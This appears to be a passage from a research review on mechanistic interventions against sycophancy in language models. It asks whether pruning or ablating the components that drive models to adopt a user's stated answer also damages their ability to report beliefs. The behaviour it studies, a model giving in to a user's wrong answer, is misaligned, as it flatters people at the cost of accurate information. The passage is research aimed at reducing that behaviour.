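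Pruning these weights should make a model less likely to adopt the answer a user names. If the weights help the model store that answer, pruning should also make it worse at reporting the answer. If they only make the model more likely to select the user's answer when asked a factual question, reporting should be unaffected. In OLMo-2-7B, selection could be disrupted for questions about a belief with little effect on questions about reality, and vice versa. Removing the directions that Steele and colleagues found for selecting a belief lowered correct answers about the belief from 96 percent to zero, and removing the ones for reality lowered correct answers about reality from 100 to 2 percent.

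No later study seems to have tested belief reporting after an intervention against sycophancy. The closest study is *Mechanist*, which asked Pythia-1B about a fact after telling it that someone believed otherwise. In one example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles when it is in New Jersey. Switching off one attention head lowered accuracy on the belief from 86 to 34 percent, while accuracy on the fact was still 71 percent. Switching off three other heads lowered accuracy on the fact from 78 to 21 percent and raised accuracy on the belief to 100 percent.

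This is a double dissociation between reporting a belief and resisting it, at least in one small model. The perfect score on beliefs is less impressive than it seems, because a model that always answered "Los Angeles" would also get one. The intervention also made the model adopt more false beliefs, whereas pruning makes it adopt fewer. The beliefs were a third party's rather than the user's.

*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* disrupted weights that it linked to theory of mind rather than to sycophancy. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two models that Shapira and colleagues pruned, disrupting at most 16 weights per million lowered scores on two kinds of false-belief story from 81.5 to 43.0 percent and from 63.5 to 27.0 percent. Scores on matched stories in which the character isn't mistaken fell less, by 0.5 to 17.5 points. These figures probably overstate the effect, because they come from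 whichever setting did the most harm to theory of mind. The damaged model was also worse at language in general, and nobody has checked whether it still gives in to users.

Testing the pruned models on beliefs would not be difficult. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) ran a similar test for a different trained behaviour. Switching off models' safety mechanisms made them attribute much more of a mind to themselves, but changed their scores on two theory-of-mind benchmarks by −1.4 and +0.2 points, neither of which was significant. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern. For sycophancy, the tests would also need false notes matched to the false beliefs.
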